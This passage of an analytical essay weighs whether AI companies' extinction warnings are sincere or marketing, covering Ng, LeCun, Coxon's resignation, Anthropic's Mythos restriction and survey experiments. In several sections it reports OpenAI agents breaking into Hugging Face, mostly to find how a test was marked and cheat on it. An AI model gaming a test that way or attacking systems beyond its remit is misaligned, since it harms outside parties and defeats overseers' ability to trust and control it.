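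SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a shutdown switch for very large models, such as those that cost $100 million to train, and made their developers liable for certain harms. *The Batch*, Ng's weekly newsletter, objected that the switch was a problem for open models that people could modify and run anywhere. But the size threshold exempted the start-ups and university groups that critics usually cite in this argument. Those groups might still have suffered if a large company had stopped publishing models for them to adapt.

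By 2026, people close to the US government were making the accusation too. In August the investor David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, called Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Another critic, Baker, supported the accusation by saying several people had told him that Amodei said Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. That is hearsay, and such ambition would not show that Amodei's fears were false.

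### The signatories' answers in 2023

Hendrycks answered the complaint about distraction by saying that people should deal with both present and future harms. In the press release he listed malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks, and he told reporters that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms. This is sensible, but it does not resolve the critics' worry that legislators have limited time. The critics, however, had not shown that a hearing about extinction replaced one about data privacy.

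He also told the *New York Times* that the statement was a "coming out" for people in the industry who had previously expressed such concerns only in private. If so, they had held these fears without using them to promote their products. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, the center hoped to show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, so that others would find it easier to speak up.

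The best answer to the charge of lobbying was the list of signatories, most of whom were academics. Russell, Bengio and Andrew Barto, a co-inventor of reinforcement learning, would gain nothing from a licensing requirement that kept out OpenAI's competitors. Hinton had left Google that spring. When Ng accused large companies of creating the fear, Hinton replied on Twitter that he had left so that he could speak freely about the threat. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reprinted the post.

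Academics do have interests of their own. An essay in Undark argued that "doomsaying is great marketing" for AI scientists too, because it suggests their work is important. It predicted that the practical result would be vague white papers, workshops and donations to computer science departments. Some professors may also find it more comfortable to sign a sentence about the far future than to change research that causes problems today. These are fair reasons not to treat a professor's signature as neutral. But climate scientists also get grants for studying a danger, and few people think that settles whether the climate is warming. Academics' interests don't settle whether the extinction warnings are right either.

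So the academic signatures are strong evidence against the claim that companies invented the fear, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they use it. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half put the chance of extinction, or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, at 10% or higher. At the time, OpenAI and its rivals employed a small fraction of the field.

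### Andrew Ng, 2023–2026

Ng made both the objection typical of critics in 2015 and the one typical of critics in 2023. In 2015, he compared the danger to overpopulation on Mars. In a June 2023 letter to his newsletter's readers, *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023) no longer argued that the danger was far off, but admitted that he struggled to see how AI could cause extinction. He wrote that the worries felt similar to those raised earlier by Musk, Gates and Hawking, but that this time prominent scientists shared them. Because he respected Hinton and Bengio, he felt obliged to keep an open mind and promised to talk to people who saw a risk.

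In the letter, Ng already suspected that worry about AI launching nuclear weapons could benefit technology companies. He thought regulators who spent their time preventing this would have less time for laws on privacy or competition, which might cost the companies money.

Ng reported back at Halloween in The Batch, in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. He wrote that the people he had consulted worried about somebody using AI to make a biological weapon, or about AI driving humans extinct by accident, as humans have done to other species. Ng found this "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He wrote that he could not prove it wouldn't happen, but that he also couldn't prove that radio signals from Earth won't lead aliens here to wipe us out.

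Ng was right to ask for details, and people who warn of extinction often give too few. But a biological weapon is a fairly specific answer, and he gives no reason in his letter to think AI couldn't help someone build one. His comparison with aliens also leaves out the billions of dollars that people are spending to make AI more capable.

In the same letter, Ng blamed several groups for spreading fear. He said that it earned speakers fees, helped charities raise money, and let legislators look tough. He also said that lobbyists for large companies, some of which would rather not compete with open models, were asking governments to require licences. He did not doubt that many worried people were sincere.

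He went further that week in an interview with the *Australian Financial Review*. Business Insider quotes him as saying that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". In his letter, he had accused lobbyists only of exploiting a fear that others already had. He called mandatory licences a "massively, colossally dumb" idea. ReadWrite's *Google Brain founder* applied those words to the idea of extinction, which he had merely called bad. He favoured laws on transparency, but thought that having no regulation would be better than having what many countries were planning.

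Musk replied that the risk came from computer clusters costing billions of dollars, not from a start-up in a garage. That answers part of the accusation, because a rule limited to such clusters would mostly burden the companies Ng suspected of wanting it.

In December Ng told a US Senate forum that companies were using fear to "pull up the ladder" behind them. According to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026), he also put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century at about one in 10 million. More than half of the researchers in the 2024 survey gave a chance of at least 10%, which is a million times higher, though their question also covered outcomes short of extinction and wasn't limited to a century. Ng's figure is surprisingly confident, given that he had written six months earlier that he was trying to understand the risk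 and had said "I don't know" about the date in 2015.

He gave his fullest account of the motives behind the warnings on 30 October 2024, in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch. He had already cited the desire for regulation and attention. He now wrote that a few entrepreneurs had also used the supposed dangers of their technology to attract investors, on the logic that a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. Others could present themselves as saviours with a safer product, or sell services to help companies comply with new laws. He also described how a person might become an alarmist without planning to, by making a mild warning, enjoying the attention, and then feeling bound to stay consistent with the warning.

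This account is better than the one he gave the Australian newspaper, because it allows for people who come to believe what they say. Ng also warned against relying on it, writing that motives are hard to guess and that he preferred to argue about the effects of particular policies. He disclosed that he was "strongly pro open source", but didn't mention in that passage that he invests in AI companies through his firm AI Fund. In the 2023 letter, his evidence that fear was putting students off AI had come from one of that firm's investments, a company that sells courses to schools.

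Ng did not follow his own advice for long. In an August 2026 interview, transcribed by the Chinese website NetEase, he accused "a handful of leading AI companies" of being "very loud voices of fear-mongering". He said that a company that has spent billions on a model suffers when somebody else releases a similar one free. According to The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026), he also still made the older objection that AI could not do every intellectual task that a person can, such as writing a PhD thesis or learning to drive somewhere unfamiliar after a few minutes' practice. The thesis was an odd example in a year when AI proved well-known conjectures. The driving example was better, and fits what Rodney Brooks had found about machines in the physical world.

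Ng changed his mind more clearly about jobs. In 2016 he wanted people to worry about unemployment instead of killer robots, and in June 2023 he was still more worried about it than the investor Marc Andreessen was. In the August interview he rejected talk of a "job apocalypse", arguing that AI could do perhaps 30–40% of the work in many jobs, which makes the remaining work more valuable. In October, at a conference in New Delhi, he included job loss among the fears that had been "great PR" for AI companies, according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026).

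That September, Ng also told Bloomberg TV that extinction was "much more science fiction than science" and that a new "wave of PR" was under way. NDTV reported that he acknowledged real risks, including AI's growing ability to attack computer systems. In New Delhi, he said OpenAI agents' break-in at the software platform Hugging Face in July was a set of engineering problems. He said people can't control aeroplanes perfectly but have made them safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults.

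That is a good description of how most technology becomes safe, and a serious reply to anyone who treats each incident as a sign of doom. It doesn't address Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would not let people make a second attempt. Ng would say that no such machine exists, but that returns the disagreement to what AI will be able to do and when, which the companies' motives don't help to settle.

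In New Delhi, Ng also argued that a business whose software does damage has an incentive to say "my rogue AI did it", and he wanted the law to hold the people responsible. DAIR had raised the same worry in 2023. By this argument, fear of AI can help a company avoid blame even if it attracts no investors and leads to no new regulations.

### Yann LeCun

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He was the only one of the three who did not sign the statement of May 2023. He objected then that the danger was too far off, writing on Twitter that it was premature to discuss making superhuman AI safe before anyone had a basic design for a machine as clever as a dog. That October, in the same week as Ng's interview, he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of massive lobbying and attempted regulatory capture. He did not withdraw his earlier objection.

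LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which let others download its main models. Licences and shutdown rules would have hurt Meta more than OpenAI. His accusation may have been correct, but he had as much at stake as the people he accused.

By October 2026 LeCun had left Meta to start his own company, AMI Labs, and his explanation of the warnings had changed. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he called Amodei "completely deluded" and later "crazy". He blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken extinction risks seriously, and thought its followers in AI laboratories were suffering from paranoia. This is hard to reconcile with the charge of calculated lobbying, since a deluded person believes his own warnings, unless Amodei is lobbying for rules he sincerely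 thinks necessary.

LeCun was equally unconcerned about the break-in at Hugging Face. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that OpenAI had built leaky sandboxes. He may be right about the sandboxes, but an agent that attacks another company because it helps with its assigned task is close to the kind of harm Russell had warned about, which requires no malice.

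LeCun also disagreed with Ng about whether extinction warnings help AI companies. Ng told his audience in New Delhi that month that talk of wiping out humanity had helped persuade investors that a company's technology was powerful. LeCun called Altman and Amodei's warnings that AI could kill everyone "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

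## The dispute after Jacob Coxon's resignation, 2026

Ng and LeCun made their October remarks amid alarm that had begun a month earlier, when Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic and announced that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone. By then, Anthropic's decision not to sell one of its models had already led critics to argue for months over whether the company used fear as advertising.

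### The Mythos restriction

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it said was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the announcement, which Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

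Anthropic therefore gave Mythos only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* presents this as a head start for defenders. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations also got access, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model that customers couldn't buy.

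The danger was hacking, not extinction, so the episode was more like OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 than the one-sentence statement of 2023. Willison defended the restriction in a post whose title, reproduced in aiflow's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026), ends with "sounds necessary to me". Zvi, in *AI #163*, thought a public release would probably have broken the internet, and pointed out that Anthropic could have used Mythos to break into almost anything itself.

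Sam Altman called the restriction "fear-based marketing". Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* points out that OpenAI released its own security tool not long afterwards and restricted access to that too. A column in Singapore, The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, made a fuller case that the restriction was marketing, citing the slick video that came with the announcement, the precedent of GPT-2, and Anthropic's plans for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

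Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of language models, changed his mind about Anthropic's Claude Mythos within a few months. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint", though he agreed with a friend that nobody outside the company could tell real concern from marketing. He then wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that "we were played". He noted that models anyone could download could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified test, and that Mythos was only somewhat better than its predecessors. When Anthropic released a new model, he summed up the company's method in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* as "scare, hype, release". He also noted that three of the people behind OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, including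 Dario Amodei, now worked at Anthropic.

In June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on public sale with what Zvi, in *AI #172*, called strong safeguards. The release doesn't show which side was right, because a company would have done this whether it wanted publicity or a few months for repairs. A better test is whether the partners fixed flaws that criminals would otherwise have used. Security experts agreed that Mythos's abilities mattered, but Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that some did not accept the most alarming claims.

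The restriction impressed people, whether or not Anthropic intended it to. *A model too powerful to release*, a lawyer's column from Paul, Weiss, treated the existence of a model too powerful for the public as reason enough to dismiss all talk of "AI hype" as obsolete. Critics say companies hope people will make exactly this inference.

### Coxon's posts and Hubinger's estimate

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He said they would soon have systems that could hack anything and acquire real power and resources.

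Coxon anticipated the objection that such warnings were publicity. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him as writing that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe everyone out before the decade is over, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He said many executives softened their language for the press and admitted their fear only in private. If he was right, the companies were publicly understating how dangerous they thought AI was, not exaggerating it as their critics alleged.

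Coxon also explained why people who fear AI keep building it. In *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Yeniçağ's Turkish version of the thread, he says that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them but thought nobody else would behave responsibly, so they had to get there first. Coxon thought American laboratories could now agree to limit their pace, since the break-in at Hugging Face had served as a warning, and that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

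Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied within hours that Coxon was correct. He personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was doing its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which means getting it to pursue the goals its makers intend, and was not clearly on track to find one. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported the exchange the next morning.

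Coxon's thread gave an early date but no probability, while Hubinger gave a probability for a period ending in 2036. Newspapers soon combined the two claims. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) attached Hubinger's probability to Coxon's date, producing a much more frightening forecast than either man had posted.

There was similar confusion over how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put it at three years in its headline. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, cited a report that he had been there for about six weeks, or at most a few months. He had spent most of the three years at OpenAI, so his short stay at Anthropic does not mean he was a novice.

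### Company leaders and politicians

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and adds that Amodei then published a plan to keep building. Amodei later warned that within a year a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Altman and Musk both backed calls to slow development. Both had reason to want a slower race if Anthropic was ahead, though that doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

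Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". The same day, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Other politicians quickly proposed their own laws, and on 29 September President Trump met AI executives, including Amodei, at the White House.

These responses are hard to see as the result of a successful lobbying plan, because a ban on superintelligence would stop Anthropic and OpenAI from pursuing their stated missions. However, Amodei evidently saw no need to protect his company from Coxon's claims. A chief executive would surely have answered differently if an employee had called the product useless.

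### Seymour and Ball

Jacobin published the essay *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* on 16 September 2026. In it, the writer Richard Seymour argued that the feared superintelligence is a fantasy and that warning of it sells AI. He called the warnings "criti-hype", Vinsel's word.

Seymour's case against the danger is that a language model has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does. Researchers may say that a model "wants" something because this helps them predict its output, but they are only describing a pattern, and a description can't cause anything. In his view, Bostrom's argument implicitly treats the description as a cause that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation.

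This is close to Searle's objection and has the same difficulty. A very powerful system that behaved as though it wanted to stay switched on would be a problem whether or not it wanted anything. Seymour has a point that such descriptions work in the circumstances researchers have tested, but it is uncertain whether they would still work for a system far more capable than today's.

According to Internazionale's Italian summary, *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), Seymour also denied that OpenAI's agents had rebelled when they attacked Hugging Face. He said engineers had given the agents tools and loosened their restrictions, and the agents did what the engineers had set them up to do. LeCun said much the same. He also thought OpenAI's mathematical announcements were exaggerated, but that complaint looked weaker by December, after AI had proved several famous conjectures.

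Seymour is more persuasive on how the belief works inside the companies. He did not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. But people who think a dangerous machine is coming anyway can tell themselves that careful people should build it first, so their fear becomes a reason to speed up. Coxon had said almost the same thing about his colleagues at Anthropic.

In an essay for Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball complained that journalists had treated Coxon and Hubinger as authorities because they worked on the technology. He thought the industry had spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and now seemed to believe it. He quoted Emily Bender's complaint that the news puts critics in a "sceptics box", and shared her view that enthusiasts and doomsayers both advertise AI's awesome power.

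Ball also said that artificial general intelligence, as companies define it, is an arbitrary collection of abilities with no scientific meaning. So he too rejects the forecast and thinks the warnings serve the industry, though he emphasizes power more than sales. He listed harms that don't require superintelligence, including energy use, lost jobs and stolen work, and accepted that people might use AI to help make biological weapons.

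He is right that someone can be good at training a model without knowing much about war, medicine or how societies cope with disasters. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who made a similar point to The Irish Times, had compared two sets of forecasts. Nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. A group of 89 people, including forecasters with unusually good records, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Véliz concluded that we can learn little about the world from such numbers, though she guessed the lower one was nearer the truth.

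But Ball goes too far when he writes that the real counter-argument is about framing rather than probabilities. If Hubinger's figure were roughly correct, who framed the debate would matter very little. A small, arbitrary set of abilities can also be dangerous if it includes hacking and writing better AI.

### Serazio

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, avoided this problem by not disputing the forecast. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) wrote that the risks may be real and the warnings may still be advertising. He joked that an AI able to wipe out civilisation could surely handle a few work emails. He argued that companies hoping to be worth trillions need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation.

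Serazio argued only that the warnings sell AI, "intentional or not", so he didn't need to guess what Coxon was thinking. This also makes his claim hard to test, because a sincere warning, a cynical one and a protest by someone who resigned would all count as marketing.

Serazio's own research doesn't support his argument especially well. He had studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and helping people start businesses. The commercials promoted AI for organising book clubs and writing letters. The companies seem to have thought that fear would put ordinary customers off, and they were probably right. In an NBC poll that March, reported by Fast Company, 57% of respondents said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. Serazio's argument works better for investors, who might buy shares in a technology even if they would rather not live with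 it.

### Newport and Marcus on sincere belief

Before Coxon resigned, Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, had called AI companies' warnings "doom trolling" in his essay *Dear AI Companies*. He imagined Ford publishing a glossy report that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and adding that it could do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers existed.

The day after Coxon's and Hubinger's posts, Newport wrote *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He argued that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether it is even possible, that many key inventions are still missing, and that making language models larger would not be nearly enough. He dismissed the idea that models will improve themselves as a story futurists have told since I. J. Good described it in the 1960s.

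Newport was repeating the objection of 2015, but without a date. Ng had also said that the necessary ideas were missing, and some of them were found within a few years. Alexander made a related complaint in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, saying that Pinker had doubted with each new generation of models that AI could get much cleverer. Newport may still be right about language models. But AI was already writing most of the code at the leading companies, so he needed to explain why that would not help them find whatever is missing.

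Newport departed from the hype charge in his second point. He conceded that OpenAI's plans for an IPO might have encouraged recklessness. But the more he talked to people connected with the companies, the more he thought that their belief in superintelligence was genuine and explained their worst behaviour. He reasoned that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race worry less about the damage they do. He thought the Hugging Face attack happened because OpenAI was desperate to do well on a hacking test that it saw as a milestone. He compared this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping one would get through without crashing.

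Newport thinks superintelligence is unreal, but his argument does not rely on the claim that warnings sell AI. He expected "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", but still wanted somebody to intervene because he thought the people in charge were "far too weird" to behave reasonably. If he is right, the companies' sincere belief in superintelligence makes them more dangerous, because a firm that only pretended to believe in it would have had less reason to take such risks.

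Marcus answered Coxon on 10 September in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), after watching the CNN presenter interview Coxon. He began by defending Coxon from people who had misstated how long he worked at Anthropic or called him a Democratic operative. Marcus thought Coxon was a good witness to what people at the two companies believed, and that Hubinger's post supported Coxon. He found it terrifying that they could believe this and carry on working.

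But testimony that people hold a belief doesn't show that the belief is true. Marcus accepted that superintelligence will presumably come eventually, but denied that it exists now or that machines are trying to take over. His main objection was that he had never seen a convincing explanation of how even a superintelligence that wanted power would kill every human being. He thought the best attempt was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, but found its account of the extinction itself weak.

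Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, had studied whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes their work. The researchers could not rule out extinction, but concluded that each route would require human action and that anyone attempting it would face serious obstacles. This is good evidence that killing everyone is harder than people assume. It is less reassuring about a permanent loss of human control, which would not require killing everyone, or about a machine that could persuade or pay people to take the necessary actions.

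Marcus also thought the warnings had made AI companies richer and more powerful. He wrote that investors put in billions more every time "doomers" scream that AI will kill us all. He blamed the people giving the warnings for failing to foresee this, though he did not think they intended it. His examples of their talent for publicity included the 2023 pause letter, which he had signed himself.

| Critic | Superintelligence | Do the warnings sell AI? | Are the people warning sincere? |
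|---|---|---|---|
| Seymour | A fantasy | Yes | Yes |
| Ball | Rests on a meaningless idea of general intelligence | Yes, and they give the industry authority | The industry seems to believe its own myth |
| Serazio | Takes no position | Yes, whether or not anyone intends it | Leaves it open |
| Newport | Far off, perhaps impossible | Not part of his main argument | Yes, which makes them reckless |
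| Marcus | Will presumably come, but not soon | Yes, as an unintended effect | Yes |

### A company's warning and an employee's

None of the five accused Coxon of lying. Other critics were less careful to distinguish between a company and someone who had just left it. Tenbarge described a campaign by billionaires to profit from panic. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, placed Coxon and Hubinger in a long line of technology promoters that included Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg, and suspected that such alarms might be motivated by an IPO or an attempt at regulatory capture. Yet Jones also called the threat from rogue AI "very real", and complained that exaggeration made people less likely to take it seriously.

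Coxon quit his job and called for limits on his former employer's main business, which are poor ways to promote a company. He could still have profited if he kept shares in it, but Zvi reported in *AI #195* in November that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity, which removes most of that motive. Hubinger, by contrast, stayed. Seymour called Hubinger's post officially sanctioned, but Hubinger had offered the number as his personal opinion. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* credited Coxon with the moral rigour to stop and called it nihilism to carry on as Hubinger had. It also suggested that the companies might be both building an extinction machine and committing fraud.

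The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* gave Coxon the benefit of the doubt but found the timing curious, with Anthropic's IPO expected that autumn. The timing would matter more if Anthropic had chosen it, as it chose the wording of its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors. A leaked copy warned that its work could pose "existential risks to humanity". Companies disclose risks in a prospectus partly because investors may sue over hidden ones, so the warning may have been a legal precaution. But the finished document also promised a transformation greater than industrialisation or electricity, and The Nation's *The Gospel According to Anthropic* described it as a religious creed that mixed reverence with omens of doom.

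The New Republic published opposing views of what Amodei's warnings did for his company. In May, *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* observed that Anthropic regularly warned of danger and then raised tens of billions of dollars. In November, after the IPO, the magazine's *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?* said that Amodei had tended to "drag his book", meaning that he talked down his own investments, a play on the Wall Street phrase for promoting them.

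### Who had changed position by December

Newport changed his position on policy the most. He called the posts by Anthropic's employees his "last straw" and began to argue for intervention against companies whose central belief he considered a fairy tale. Marcus became harsher about the people who warn of extinction but still thought rules were needed. Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that on 5 October Marcus predicted AI would lead to deaths and said that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety framework was enough.

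The journalist Mark O'Connell spent months among Bostrom's circle for a book published in 2017, but did not believe their warnings. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) admitted to "complicated feelings" now that their ideas were no longer on the fringe. Two days before Anthropic's shares went on sale, Ben Recht, a computer scientist in California, published *The Doom Franchise*. Recht (2026) compared the forecasts of extinction to 1970s computer models that predicted environmental collapse, and called the forecasters a "millenarian death cult". None of the five main critics seems to have accepted the extinction forecast by early December.

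## Whether the warnings overstate AI and help its makers

Critics who call extinction warnings a "sales pitch" make several factual claims, and the evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

### AI's abilities in December 2026

AI companies have certainly exaggerated their models' abilities. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman said it was like an expert with a doctorate in every subject. The model disappointed many users, and two of President Trump's advisers took this as evidence against the warnings. In *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovenian version of an article for MIT Technology Review, Lovely reports that David Sacks declared the predictions of doom wrong and that Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence a harmful distraction, now effectively disproved.

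That judgement lasted about a year. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. In November, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described on his blog, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. The conjecture is, roughly, that no short recipe of additions and multiplications can calculate a quantity called the permanent from a large square table of numbers.

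A proof is unusually good evidence against the hype charge because nobody has to trust the company to accept it. Both companies supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. But the October results also show that the ability is uneven. According to Zvi, the model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it made no useful progress on roughly nine in ten. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) listed as a future milestone a machine that routinely comes up with theorems good enough for top journals and proves them. AI can now do much of the proving, but people supplied the problems in October.

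Cryptography is closer to the dangers that people warn about, because banks and governments rely on codes that nobody can break in a reasonable time. One common code, RSA, is secure only while it is too hard to factor a very large number into its two primes. The public record for factoring such a number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. In September 2026, according to PostQuantum.com, engineers using AI agents raised it to 862 bits and then to 896. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the primes. But the agents had adapted existing software to run on faster chips, so this was impressive engineering rather than a new way to break codes.

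In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had found other cryptographic weaknesses, reported them to the US government and restricted access to them. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Outsiders can't check these findings, and a critic may reasonably compare them to the companies' earlier claims about GPT-2 and Mythos. But the *New York Times* had reported that the National Security Agency, which has no shares to sell and so lacks that motive to exaggerate, asked both companies to pause such research.

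The best case that people still overstate what AI can do comes from AI companies' own records. METR's well-known chart shows the longest tasks that AI can finish, measured by how long a person would need for them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, compares this chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. METR's test tasks are tidier than most work because a computer has to be able to mark the answers. On real work at OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict.

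OpenAI released figures that made its own systems look less advanced than outside forecasters had expected. The figures are good evidence against forecasts of superintelligence next year, though Naam still calls the systems' abilities impressive. Their release fits poorly with the charge that warnings about AI are hype.

Lifland and colleagues relied heavily on METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company to produce the estimate, and Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to do this work, so readers have good reason to want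 independent confirmation of the estimate.

### What the results leave open about extinction

An AI that proves theorems may still be unable to kill everyone, and mathematics suits AI unusually well because a proof needs no experiment. In an open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander, Steven Pinker argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that some later model will surpass people too. He is probably right about the trend, but Pinker's point about knowledge would hold however many theorems AI proved, because a system designing a pathogen would still have to wait for laboratory results.

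The break-in at Hugging Face is more direct evidence about the danger, because it shows what capable agents did. METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, investigated it at OpenAI's invitation. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports their finding that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test was marked so that they could cheat. The agents did real harm in pursuit of a trivial goal, but the attack is little evidence of whether such agents could defeat everyone who tried to stop them.

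Some alarming estimates also use a much lower threshold than extinction. In a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, either a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so a bad enough computer virus could qualify without killing anyone.

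### How the warnings affect people who read them

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, have tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments they ran between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

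Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about harms AI already causes or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so the groups' texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

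The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. The last column gives the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least this large, corrected for the number of effects tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
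| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Seriousness of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Seriousness of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
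| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The only sign that extinction stories distract people from present harms is the 0.42-point fall in the second experiment, which did not appear in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group of the third experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that extinction stories do not reduce concern about present harms.

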